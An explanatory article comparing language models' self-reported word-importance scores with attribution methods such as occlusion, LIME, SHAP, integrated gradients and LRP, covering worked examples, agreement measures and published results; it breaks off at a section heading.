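# Do language models' own word-importance scores match occlusion, LIME and other attribution methods?

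## What is being compared when a model says which words mattered?

People often use large language models to classify texts, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative or food recalls by type of hazard. Researchers who want to know which words in a review led to its label can ask the model, which then outputs a list of words or a score for each word. This output is called a *self-explanation*. Researchers can also compute scores without asking the model, either by changing the review and measuring how the prediction changes or by tracing the calculation through the network. Procedures that do this are called *attribution methods*, and the most widely used are occlusion, LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods. Since 2023, several research groups have collected self-explanations and run attribution methods on the same texts to see whether the scores match.

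Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, collected word-importance scores from ChatGPT. They asked it to score every word and punctuation mark in a film review from −1 (negative sentiment) to 1 (positive sentiment), then give a label, then a confidence between 0 and 1. One review read "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education." ChatGPT gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else, including the full stop. It then labelled the review 1, for positive, with a confidence of 1.0.

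In that exchange the scores came before the label, an order called explain-then-predict. Huang and colleagues also tried predict-then-explain, in which the label comes first. For a review beginning "A film that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject", ChatGPT gave the label 1 with a confidence of 0.8, then scored "rhythms" 0.7, "inside" and "experience" 0.6, and "the" 0.1. Both exchanges used full-score prompts, which require a number for every word. A top-k prompt requests only the k most important words. When given a top-k prompt for the same review, again with the label first, ChatGPT listed "rhythms", "experience" and "watch", although "watch" had scored only 0.4 in the full list, below "inside", "film" and "subject".

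Some self-explanations contain no numbers. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked the open-weight model Llama 3-8B for the sentiment of a review that mentions hints that a film could be a blast. The model answered that the review was negative and, when asked for the most important phrase, returned "Alas, these are only hints." In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) use "self-explanation" more broadly, to include free-text justifications and the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Word scores and word lists are a narrower kind of self-explanation, and they are convenient here because researchers can compare them directly with the output of an attribution method.

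### From a prompt to a number

Older text classifiers often ended in a layer with one output per class, so a researcher could read the probability that a review was "positive" directly from that layer. A prompted language model has no such layer. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then adds one token to the text. To use the model as a classifier, the researcher writes instructions, puts the review after them, and reads the label from the text the model generates.

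Most attribution methods need a number, f(x), that can change by small amounts. A label alone is too coarse, because deleting one word from a review seldom turns positive into negative. Researchers who have the model's weights, or whose provider reports token probabilities, can use the probability of the label token. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, apply attribution methods to this probability and to a contrastive version, the probability of the answer minus that of a specific rival. For a film review, this would be the probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, instead explain differences between logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

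Huang and colleagues could not get token probabilities from ChatGPT, so they used the confidence it stated in its answer as f(x). This number is generated text and tends to be round, such as 0.9 or 0.8. Nothing in the set-up ties it to the probability that the network assigned to the label. An attribution method applied to this number therefore explains changes in the stated confidence, which may or may not follow that probability.

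The instructions are also part of f, so Huang and colleagues treat one model under two prompts as, in effect, two models. To score the word "like" in "I really like this movie", they remove it, send the shortened sentence to ChatGPT under the same long prompt, including the request for word scores, and discard the word scores it returns. They make an exception for top-k prompts. A model can produce a top-k list only if the prompt asks for one, and that changes the model, so they treat the list as an outside explanation of the model under the full-score prompt. They also have ChatGPT always choose the most probable next token, because with random sampling the same review can yield a different number on every call.

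### Faithful, plausible, or both

The scores for "entertainment" and "education" look right, and most people would pick the same words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality *plausibility*, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's decision. Earlier work had often conflated the two. An explanation can have either one without the other, and they argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge who sees a forecast of reoffending with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it will rely on reasons that played no part in the forecast.

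Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing them with a *human rationale*, the words that human annotators marked as the grounds for a label. Randl and colleagues used film reviews in which annotators had marked the passages that supported the label, and titles of food recalls that experts had annotated with the reason for the recall. To compare these with numerical scores, they give every token in a marked passage the value 1 and every other token a value close to zero, then divide each value by the total. They convert phrases that a model picks out in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a single reference rationale hides valid alternatives, because annotators of hate speech, for instance, may read the same post differently and give different reasons for their labels.

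People's agreement with an explanation does not show that it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Correct labels do not help either, since an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes. Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because they would learn that highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

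Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and check an explanation against it, so researchers use substitutes for that check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these substitutes rest on different assumptions, which means verdicts on faithfulness can vary by task and model. Every list of word scores also relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. They note that much of the field relies on this assumption, though they do not necessarily endorse it. Language often violates it, as when "not" has little effect by itself but a large effect in front of "good".

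Like self-explanations, attribution methods are substitutes for a process that nobody can see. Each method defines importance precisely, but the definitions differ.

### Scores from deleted words

*Occlusion* has the simplest definition. Delete one word, run the model again, and record the change:

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

A positive score means that the word raised the prediction. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasure as a general way to study networks that process language, and applied it to words, phrases and units inside the network. It also examined cases where erasing something improves the decision, to find what a model wrongly attends to. Other authors call the same calculation leave-one-out. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use it as their reference for judging faster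 methods. They value it because it depends only on what the model outputs for a given input, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores.

Deletion can mean several things. Huang and colleagues remove the word, which leaves text such as "is a great movie". ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify such fragments until the prompt told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. Ye and colleagues leave the word in place, so the other words keep their original positions, and block the network's attention to that word in every layer.

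An invented example shows what occlusion measures. Suppose a short review contains the words "moving" and "wonderful", and a model gives the review and its shortened copies these positive scores:

| Words left in the review | Positive score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "moving" only | 0.90 |
| "wonderful" only | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.94 |

Occlusion starts from the full review, which scores 0.94, and removes one word at a time. Without "moving" the score falls to 0.92, so "moving" gets 0.02. Without "wonderful" it falls to 0.90, so "wonderful" gets 0.04. Together the two words raise the score by 0.44, but each looks almost irrelevant because the score stays high as long as the other remains.

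Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the same effect in a small network and call it saturation. Their network has two inputs, both switched on, and either one alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum, so switching off just one changes nothing. Removing one input at a time can also overstate importance. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give a case in which the output is 1 if two inputs are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the output to 0, so each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the effect they are supposed to explain.

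*LIME*, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier, and for text it runs as follows:

1. Make many copies of the review, each with a random number of randomly chosen words deleted. The original version describes each copy only by which words are present or absent, whatever representation the classifier itself uses, so a word that occurs twice disappears from both places.
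2. Run the model on every copy and record its prediction f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the full review, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the cosine distance between the two texts and σ sets how quickly the weights fall.
4. Fit a linear model to the predictions. It has one coefficient per word, and the fit minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between the model's predictions and its own. The coefficients are the scores.

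Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words receive a score, because a person can take in only so many. They concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the review in question, and they suggest reporting how well the linear explanation fits.

In the invented example there are only four possible copies. A linear fit that gives all four the same weight assigns 0.21 to "moving" and 0.23 to "wonderful", around ten and six times their occlusion scores. But it fits badly, missing each of the four values by 0.095 and predicting an impossible probability of 1.035 for the full review. If the full review instead has a weight of 1, the copies with one word missing have 0.5 and the copy with neither word has 0.1, the scores drop to about 0.10 and 0.12. The more a LIME user concentrates the weight near the full text, the closer the scores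 come to those of occlusion. The choice of σ therefore partly determines what "important" means, and it can change the scores by half without any change in the model.

*Shapley values* come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are words. Start from a text with no words, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when each word arrives. Then average over all possible orders. For a text of n words the result is

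φ(w) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with w) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out w, and |S| is the number of words in it. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before w.

In the invented review, the two words can be added in either order. Adding "moving" first raises the score from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40, and "wonderful" then adds 0.04. Adding "wonderful" first raises the score by 0.42, and "moving" then adds 0.02. The average gains are 0.21 for "moving" and 0.23 for "wonderful", which sum to 0.44, the full difference between the score with both words and the score with neither. These averages match the unweighted linear fit, as they always do with two words, but with more words the two calculations generally give different results.

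Exact Shapley values need the model's prediction for every subset of words, and a review of 18 words has 262,144 subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore proposed *SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that defines importance by Shapley values and offers several ways to estimate them. One way, which they took over from earlier work, samples subsets or orders at random. Their own Kernel SHAP instead keeps LIME's regression and replaces its weights. For a text of n words, a copy that keeps k of them gets the weight

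(n − 1) / [ (n choose k) × k × (n − k) ]

LIME gives a copy of the text less weight the more words it is missing. Kernel SHAP gives large weights to copies with nearly all the words or hardly any, and small weights to those in between. With 18 words, a copy that keeps one word weighs nearly 13,000 times as much as a copy that keeps nine. The full text and the empty text have infinite weight, so the fit must match the model exactly at those two points. In the invented example, the fit must therefore pass through 0.50 and 0.94, and the closest fit to the other two values again gives word scores of 0.21 and 0.23.

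Lundberg and Lee justify these weights with a theorem. Among explanations that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values meet three requirements: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets no score, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME's usual weights are heuristic and can violate these requirements. But the theorem does not specify what it means for a word to be absent. The original SHAP averages over values that the missing features could have taken, while Naudot and colleagues leave the missing parts out of the prompt and use the model's response to an empty string as the starting point.

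They also show that random output can undo the guarantee about sums. When the scores for all words are added up, the prediction for each partial text is added in some places and subtracted in others, so these terms cancel. If the model returns 0.90 for a text on one call and 0.80 for the same text on the next, the terms may not cancel. Storing the first answer and reusing it restores the guarantee, but the scores then explain one draw of the model's output.

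Rounding causes a different problem. Suppose the model in the invented example writes its confidence to one decimal. The four scores become 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and occlusion gives 0 to both words. Shapley values are less affected, at 0.2 each, but they no longer rank "wonderful" above "moving". Huang and colleagues had this problem with both prompt orders, as occlusion gave exactly zero for more than half of the words in each.

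### Scores from inside the network

Researchers with access to the network itself can compute scores without deleting anything. A word enters a language model as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Calculus gives the rate at which the output changes as each of those numbers changes, and these rates make up the *gradient*. Ye and colleagues score each token by adding up the absolute values of its rates, a measure known as the gradient norm. It is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word raises or lowers the output.

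*Gradient×input* keeps the sign. It multiplies each rate by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that the product approximates how much the output would change if the input were set to zero, assuming the network is linear over that range. The method therefore resembles occlusion but takes less computation. However, networks are not linear, and an embedding full of zeros is not the same as a missing word.

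Gradients can also miss important inputs when the output is saturated. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network with two redundant inputs, the gradient for both inputs is zero once the output has reached its maximum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler example, a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x could have produced the output.

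Their remedy is *integrated gradients*. It picks a baseline input x′, for text usually an embedding of zeros, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, collecting gradients along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output, i is the index of one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the text minus the output for the baseline, much as Shapley values sum to the output with all the words minus the output with none. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps.

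The invented review can illustrate this as well, with some licence. Suppose one could fade each word in gradually, with m for "moving" and v for "wonderful" both running from 0 to 1, and suppose the score followed the simplest formula that passes through all four values:

0.50 + 0.40m + 0.42v − 0.38mv

At the full review, where m and v are both 1, the gradient is 0.02 for "moving" and 0.04 for "wonderful", the same as the occlusion scores. The gradients averaged along the straight line from no words to both words are 0.21 and 0.23, the same as the Shapley values. The differences between the methods therefore depend less on technique than on whether a method uses only the immediate surroundings of the full text or the whole path from an empty text to the full one.

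The correspondence between attribution methods is looser in real networks. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline values of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients credit the whole output to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, say that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

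*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works backwards from the output score. In each layer, every unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed, until the whole score is distributed over the input tokens. You et al. note that LRP gives exactly the same result as occlusion in a purely linear network. According to *Not Just a Black Box*, it reduces to gradient×input whenever all the activation functions are piecewise linear.

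Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply quantities by one another, especially in the attention mechanism, which sets how much each token draws on the others. LRP needs an extra rule for these products, and Arras and colleagues compare two. The older rule treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the other factor. The newer one, AttnLRP, splits the relevance evenly between the two factors.

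You et al. show why an even split is awkward, using the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4, the even split gives the three inputs relevance 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. The two networks compute the same function but get different explanations. Occlusion gives every input 24 in both networks, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. Its scores are consistent, but they add up to 72, not 24.

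### Access and cost

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP's general-purpose estimates need only the model's outputs, so anyone who can send it a prompt can use them. Gradient methods and LRP need the weights. This is why Huang and colleagues, who worked with ChatGPT, could compare its self-explanations only with occlusion and LIME, while Randl and colleagues, who ran open models on their own hardware, could compute gradient×input. The costs for a review of 18 words, about the average length in Huang and colleagues' data, differ by orders of magnitude:

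| Method | Needs the weights? | Computation for one review |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | No | Part of the answer itself |
| Occlusion | No | 19 calls, one for the full text and one per word |
| LIME | No | 5,000 calls by default in the standard software |
| Shapley values, exact | No | 262,144 calls |
| Shapley values, sampled | No | About 18 calls per sampled order |
| Gradient norm, gradient×input | Yes | One forward and one backward pass |
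| Integrated gradients | Yes | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| LRP | Yes | Similar to gradient×input |

LIME was designed for classifiers that could easily be called 5,000 times to explain one prediction. Its inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues, could explain a prediction made by a thousand decision trees on a laptop in under three seconds. That many calls were impractical through a paid connection to ChatGPT, so Huang and colleagues used only ten randomly altered copies of the text per token, or 183 copies per explanation on average. One explanation still took about 20 minutes. Fitting LIME's regression to fewer copies makes its scores noisier, so some of the difference between a self-explanation and LIME may be noise in LIME.

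Self-explanations take little extra computation, but no formula defines their scores. By contrast, Shapley values must sum to the change in the prediction, and an occlusion score is the difference between two predictions. One reviewer in Huang and colleagues' data remarked that it is never a good sign when the star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8, "sign" 0.6, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. Its scores for the whole sentence add up to +2.3, although it correctly labeled the sentence negative. The scores look more like the sentiment of each word on its own than a breakdown of the decision, and the prompt invited that interpretation by defining −1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive.

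A model asked about the invented review might well give "moving" a score of 0.8 and "wonderful" 0.9. Occlusion gives them 0.02 and 0.04, and their Shapley values are 0.21 and 0.23. The model could be accurately reporting that either word is enough to make the review positive. It could equally be scoring the words by their ordinary meanings, in which case it would have given the same scores whatever had determined its label.

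## How is agreement measured, and how well do attribution methods agree with each other?

A model's own word-importance scores can't be compared directly with occlusion scores because the two are on different scales. If the model gives "moving" a score of 0.8 and occlusion gives it 0.02, the gap doesn't show that they disagree. Scores from two attribution methods have the same problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 24 said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Instead, 21 said that two explanations disagreed if they had different top features. The data scientists also looked at the direction in which a feature pushed the prediction (19), the order of the top features (18), and the relative order of particular features (16),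 such as whether salary counted for more than credit score in a loan decision.

### The measures and their chance levels

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into the first six measures below. The other five are standard statistics. The last column gives the average result for random scores on an 18-word review with three words in each list, the same sizes as when Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for three words from a review.

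| Measure | Definition | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Words in both top-k lists, divided by k | 17% |
| Rank agreement | Words at the same position in both lists, divided by k | 6% |
| Sign agreement | Words in both lists with the same sign, divided by k | 8% |
| Signed rank agreement | Words with the same position and sign, divided by k | 3% |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all word pairs that both methods put in the same order | 50% |
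| Spearman's ρ | Correlation between the two sets of ranks | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in opposite order, divided by all pairs | 0 |
| Pearson's r | Correlation between the scores themselves | 0 |
| F1 | Twice the number of shared words, divided by the combined length of both lists | 17% |
| Jaccard index | Shared words, divided by the words that appear in either list | 11% |
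| Cohen's κ | Share of words that both lists treat alike, corrected for chance | 0 |

The chance level is 17% because each word in the first list has a 3 in 18 chance of being in the second. Two random lists therefore share half a word on average, or a sixth of their length, and 56% of the time they share nothing. The chance level rises with k and falls with the length of the text, so a feature agreement of 40% is well above chance for 3 words out of 18 but below chance for 10 out of 18. The figures for the two sign measures assume that positive and negative scores are equally common.

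F1 and Cohen's κ suit explanations that only mark words, such as human rationales. The formula for κ is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of words that both lists mark or both leave unmarked, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two three-word lists for the 18-word review have two words in common. They treat 16 of the 18 words alike, which is 89%, but most of those are words that neither list marks. F1 is 0.67, κ is 0.60 and the Jaccard index is 0.50, all for the same two lists.

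Two methods can also agree on which features matter but disagree about their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which uses loan data rather than text, SHAP and LIME share eight of their top ten features. Kendall's τ between their rankings of those eight is only 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features. LIME's top feature ranks eleventh in SHAP.

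Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients normally cover every word in the text, including the many that hardly matter. An 18-word review has 153 pairs of words. If only three words are important, 105 of those pairs contain only unimportant words. Two methods could agree perfectly on the top three and their order, put the other 15 in random order, and still have an average Kendall's τ of only 0.31. For a 40-word text with three important words, the average would be 0.15. Two methods with a low τ may therefore still agree on the words that a reader would look at first.

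Pearson's r depends more on the largest scores than rank measures do, and it can contradict them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. In one, two nearly identical sets of scores have a Pearson correlation of 1, but their ranks differ widely because tiny differences reorder scores that are almost equal. In the other, Pearson's r is −0.83 but Spearman's ρ is 1.00, because the two sets have the same magnitudes and Schwarzschild and colleagues rank by magnitude, ignoring sign. Under that convention, a word that one method scores as strongly positive and another as strongly negative can count as perfect agreement.

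### What ties do

Attribution methods usually produce scores such as 0.6423, so two words rarely get the same score. Language models tend to give round numbers, which makes ties more common. In ChatGPT's scores for "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education ." two tokens score 0.75, two score 0.5 and five score 0, so 12 of the 36 pairs are tied.

Suppose an attribution method ranks all nine tokens without ties and never contradicts ChatGPT, so that all 24 of the pairs that ChatGPT does order come out the same way. The result still depends on how the researcher handles the other 12:

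| Measure and treatment of ties | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ, tied words share their average rank | 0.90 |
| Spearman's ρ, ties broken at random | 0.82 on average |
| Kendall's τ, denominator corrected for ties | 0.82 |
| Kendall's τ, no correction | 0.67 |
| Feature agreement for the top 3, ties broken at random | 83% on average |
| Rank agreement for the top 3, ties broken at random | 50% on average |

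Huang and colleagues break ties at random. On average, ChatGPT used only 2.72 different scores per review when it explained before predicting and 5.69 when it predicted first. Even if three scores were spread evenly over 18 words, 45 of the 153 word pairs would be tied. Coarse scores therefore limit how high some agreement measures can go, and the limit is lower when ChatGPT explains first. Comparisons between two attribution methods with finely graded scores don't have this limit.

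### Results on earlier models

Most of the evidence on how well attribution methods agree on text comes from models much smaller than today's. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT traces how far each unit's activation departs from a reference value. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, the first building on integrated gradients and the second on DeepLIFT. The study applied all five methods to a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions, and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. It used two sentiment classification tasks and three tasks that require comparing two sentences. For each task, it explained 500 test examples and computed Kendall's τ over all tokens.

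The average τ was 0.27. For the BiLSTM it was 0.43 and for DistilBERT only 0.11. Without ties, pairwise rank agreement equals (τ + 1)/2, so the methods ordered about 71% of word pairs alike on the BiLSTM and about 55% on DistilBERT, where coin tosses would give 50%. These averages leave out each SHAP approximation paired with its parent method, since such pairs agree by construction. Results on short film reviews show how much the model matters:

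| Pair of methods | τ on the BiLSTM | τ on DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agree closely on the BiLSTM but are nearly unrelated on DistilBERT for the same task, so testing only the BiLSTM would have overstated how well the two methods agree.

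Krishna and colleagues compared the top words and full rankings from LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. They trained an LSTM, a network similar to Neely's BiLSTM, to sort news into four topics. They ran the sampling methods until more samples no longer changed the scores much, so random noise explains little of the disagreement. For the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text length, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 by chance. Two of the gradient methods, plain gradients and gradient×input, reached a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.25 by chance. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4.

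Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, examined how the choice of k affects agreement. They used DistilBERT on pairs of sentences to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their measure, agreement@k, takes every token that at least one method puts in its top k and averages the share of methods that do so. For two methods, it runs from 0.5, when the lists have nothing in common, to 1. Agreement between LIME and a version of SHAP was clearly the highest, especially for small k. For most other pairs of methods, agreement rose as k grew, partly because the lists must coincide once k reaches the length of the text.

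They therefore let k vary, counting a token as important if its score is higher than its neighbours' and above the average for the text. This gave about 4.5 tokens per example for SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, where human annotators had marked 4 on average. It improved agreement over a fixed k of 4 by at most 0.02 for individual pairs. A year later, in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), the same three researchers compared their figures with random baselines. Average agreement was 0.61, compared with 0.54 for random lists of about 4 tokens. If both lists are equally long, 0.61 means that they share roughly 36% of their tokens. Agreement varied widely between pairs. LIME and SHAP reached 0.78, or about 72% of tokens in common, while integrated gradients agreed with other methods no better than with a randomly shuffled copy of its own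 scores.

*Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) tested summarisation instead of classification, and added up token scores to compare sentences instead of words. It used 500 BBC articles and 500 longer articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with a different transformer summarising each set. On the BBC articles, Spearman's ρ was 0.64 between DeepLIFT and attention weights, but 0.10 between LIME and attention. On the longer articles, the highest value was 0.44. Aswani and Shetty then split each article into segments on a single theme and explained each segment separately. On the longer articles, this doubled the feature agreement between attention and Gradient SHAP for the top four sentences, from 0.33 to 0.67. But a segment has fewer sentences than an article, so more overlap is expected by chance. The rank correlations did not improve, and the one between DeepLIFT and attention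 on the BBC articles fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which suggests that much of the gain came from having fewer sentences to choose from.

### Measurements since 2025

Newer studies have used larger models, though few compare the standard methods word by word. *PLEX* (2025) tests a method that scores words without altering the text, for classifiers based on large language models. In an emotion-detection task, the method's top word matched LIME's nearly 80% of the time. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose as more words were compared. *PLEX* presents the rise as growing consensus on the broader set of important words, but longer lists overlap more easily anyway.

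In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni, Amir and colleagues had Llama 3 models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. They ranked the five by how closely the input words that influenced the explanation matched those that influenced the answer, once with LIME and once with a form of integrated gradients. Over 10,880 questions, the two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top-three score was about 0.6. Random rankings of five explanations would also match on the best one 20% of the time and share 60% of their top three, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement between the methods moderate.

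Attention weights are an even worse substitute for deletion. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, deleted sentences one at a time from the prompts of eleven models, including GPT-4o and Llama models with 70 billion parameters. One model's attention weights explained at most 6% of the variance in another model's deletion scores, and usually less than 1%. One model's deletion scores explained a median of 45% of the variance in another's, so in this comparison changing the method made more difference than changing the model.

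Agreement is higher in some other settings. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 among SHAP and two gradient methods on film reviews, although it scored features inside the network rather than words. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared the top 20 tokens from five methods and found that the methods converged for well-defined disease categories but diverged when the diagnosis was ambiguous.

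There is therefore no single level of agreement that self-explanations should be expected to reach. A τ of 0.1 with LIME would be ordinary for an attribution method on DistilBERT but poor for one on a BiLSTM. To show that self-explanations disagree with attribution methods as much as those methods disagree with each other, researchers have to test both on the same model and texts, with the same measure and k. Huang and colleagues did this for ChatGPT and found high disagreement between every pair, including between occlusion and LIME.

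### Why correct calculations can disagree

The invented review in which "moving" and "wonderful" each sufficed for a high score shows how two exact calculations can produce conflicting rankings. Add a third word, "brisk", that raises the score by 0.05 whatever else the review contains:

| Word | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| "brisk" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "wonderful" | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| "moving" | 0.02 | 0.21 |

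Occlusion ranks "brisk" first and Shapley values rank it last, and Spearman's ρ between the two rankings is −0.5. Both calculations are correct. The rankings differ because occlusion measures only the effect of removing each word from the full review, while Shapley values also count what each word adds when other words are absent.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that disagreement between two methods is informative only if both use the same definition of the model's output when features are missing, the same baseline, the same path from baseline to input and the same way of altering the text. Plain gradients and Kernel SHAP, for example, measure different quantities, so they should be expected to disagree. When methods disagree, the paper recommends first checking that both explain the same output number and score the same units, whether tokens, words or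 phrases.

Agreement scores depend on whether tokens or phrases are counted. Kamp and colleagues looked at phrases such as "the ships" that several methods had singled out. Plain gradients almost always put the noun in the top four. In about half of those cases, gradient×input included the article "the". This counts as disagreement when agreement is measured by shared tokens, even though both methods point to the same phrase. When Kamp and colleagues counted phrases instead, average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69, while the chance level rose only from 0.54 to 0.57.

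Rankings of neighbouring words can also be unstable within a single method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment that creates ten variants of a language model by making small random changes to its weights, then ranks tokens by attention in each. For 88% of adjacent token pairs, the order flipped in more than a tenth of comparisons. Adjacent words such as "very" and "good" carry much of their information jointly, so there may be no stable fact about which matters more.

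Low agreement is sometimes evidence against a method. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both designed to approximate Shapley values, but their average τ was only 0.28 in Neely and colleagues' tests, so they cannot both be close to those values. The correlation does not show which one is inaccurate, or whether both are.

### Agreement as a test of quality

Some researchers have judged explanations by how well they agree with other methods. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights are not a faithful explanation, partly because the weights correlate weakly with gradient and occlusion scores. Others then cited higher correlations with established methods as evidence that their own versions of attention were more faithful. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and argue against it.

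Neely and colleagues object that using agreement as a test assumes there is an ideal ranking, and that a method is better the closer it comes to it. There may be no such ranking. A list of word scores compresses a complicated calculation, and several different lists may be equally faithful to it. People also find it hard to rank words. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is hard to say which is more important, so annotators usually just mark words instead of ranking them. If agreement were a valid test, the DistilBERT results would also imply that at most one of the methods comes near the ideal, without showing which. Neely and colleagues recommend testing each method's quality directly, and using rank correlation to grade methods only where the true ranking is known. They still find it useful for showing that two methods are not interchangeable.

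Kamp and colleagues are more willing to treat agreement as evidence of faithfulness. They argue that, as with reproducibility in science, a finding confirmed by different means is more likely to be right, so a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be unfaithful. On this basis they suspect that gradient×input and integrated gradients, which often failed to beat the random baseline, are unfaithful. They add that some methods correlate by design, which makes it hard to choose a representative set. This is a serious limitation, because if the set includes several related methods, an accurate method that disagrees with them will look unfaithful. In the BiLSTM results above, the highest τ by far is the 0.97 between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, a method derived from it.

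Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that agreement can rise because the model changes, with no improvement in the methods. They trained small networks on tabular data, including Californian house prices, and rewarded them during training when plain gradients and integrated gradients gave similar scores. Pairwise rank agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, rose from 56% to 79%, although the training had used neither. They suggest that the training pushes a network towards linear behaviour, and many of these methods agree on a linear function.

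## What did the first ChatGPT study find?

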